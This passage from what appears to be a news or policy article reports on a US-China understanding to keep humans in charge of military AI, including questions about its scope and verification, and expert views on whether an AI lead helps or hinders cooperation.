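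VOA found that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. The Czech site volny.centrum.cz points out in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that China's published account said countries should keep AI under human control but didn't mention weapons. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, but neither government has explained which operations it covers or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Approving hundreds of AI-selected targets might count as human involvement, even if the commander has no time to examine them.

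Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. He says cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Anthropic would expect a larger American lead to make cooperation easier. If Bauschard is right, a larger lead could instead convince Chinese leaders that they were running out of time.
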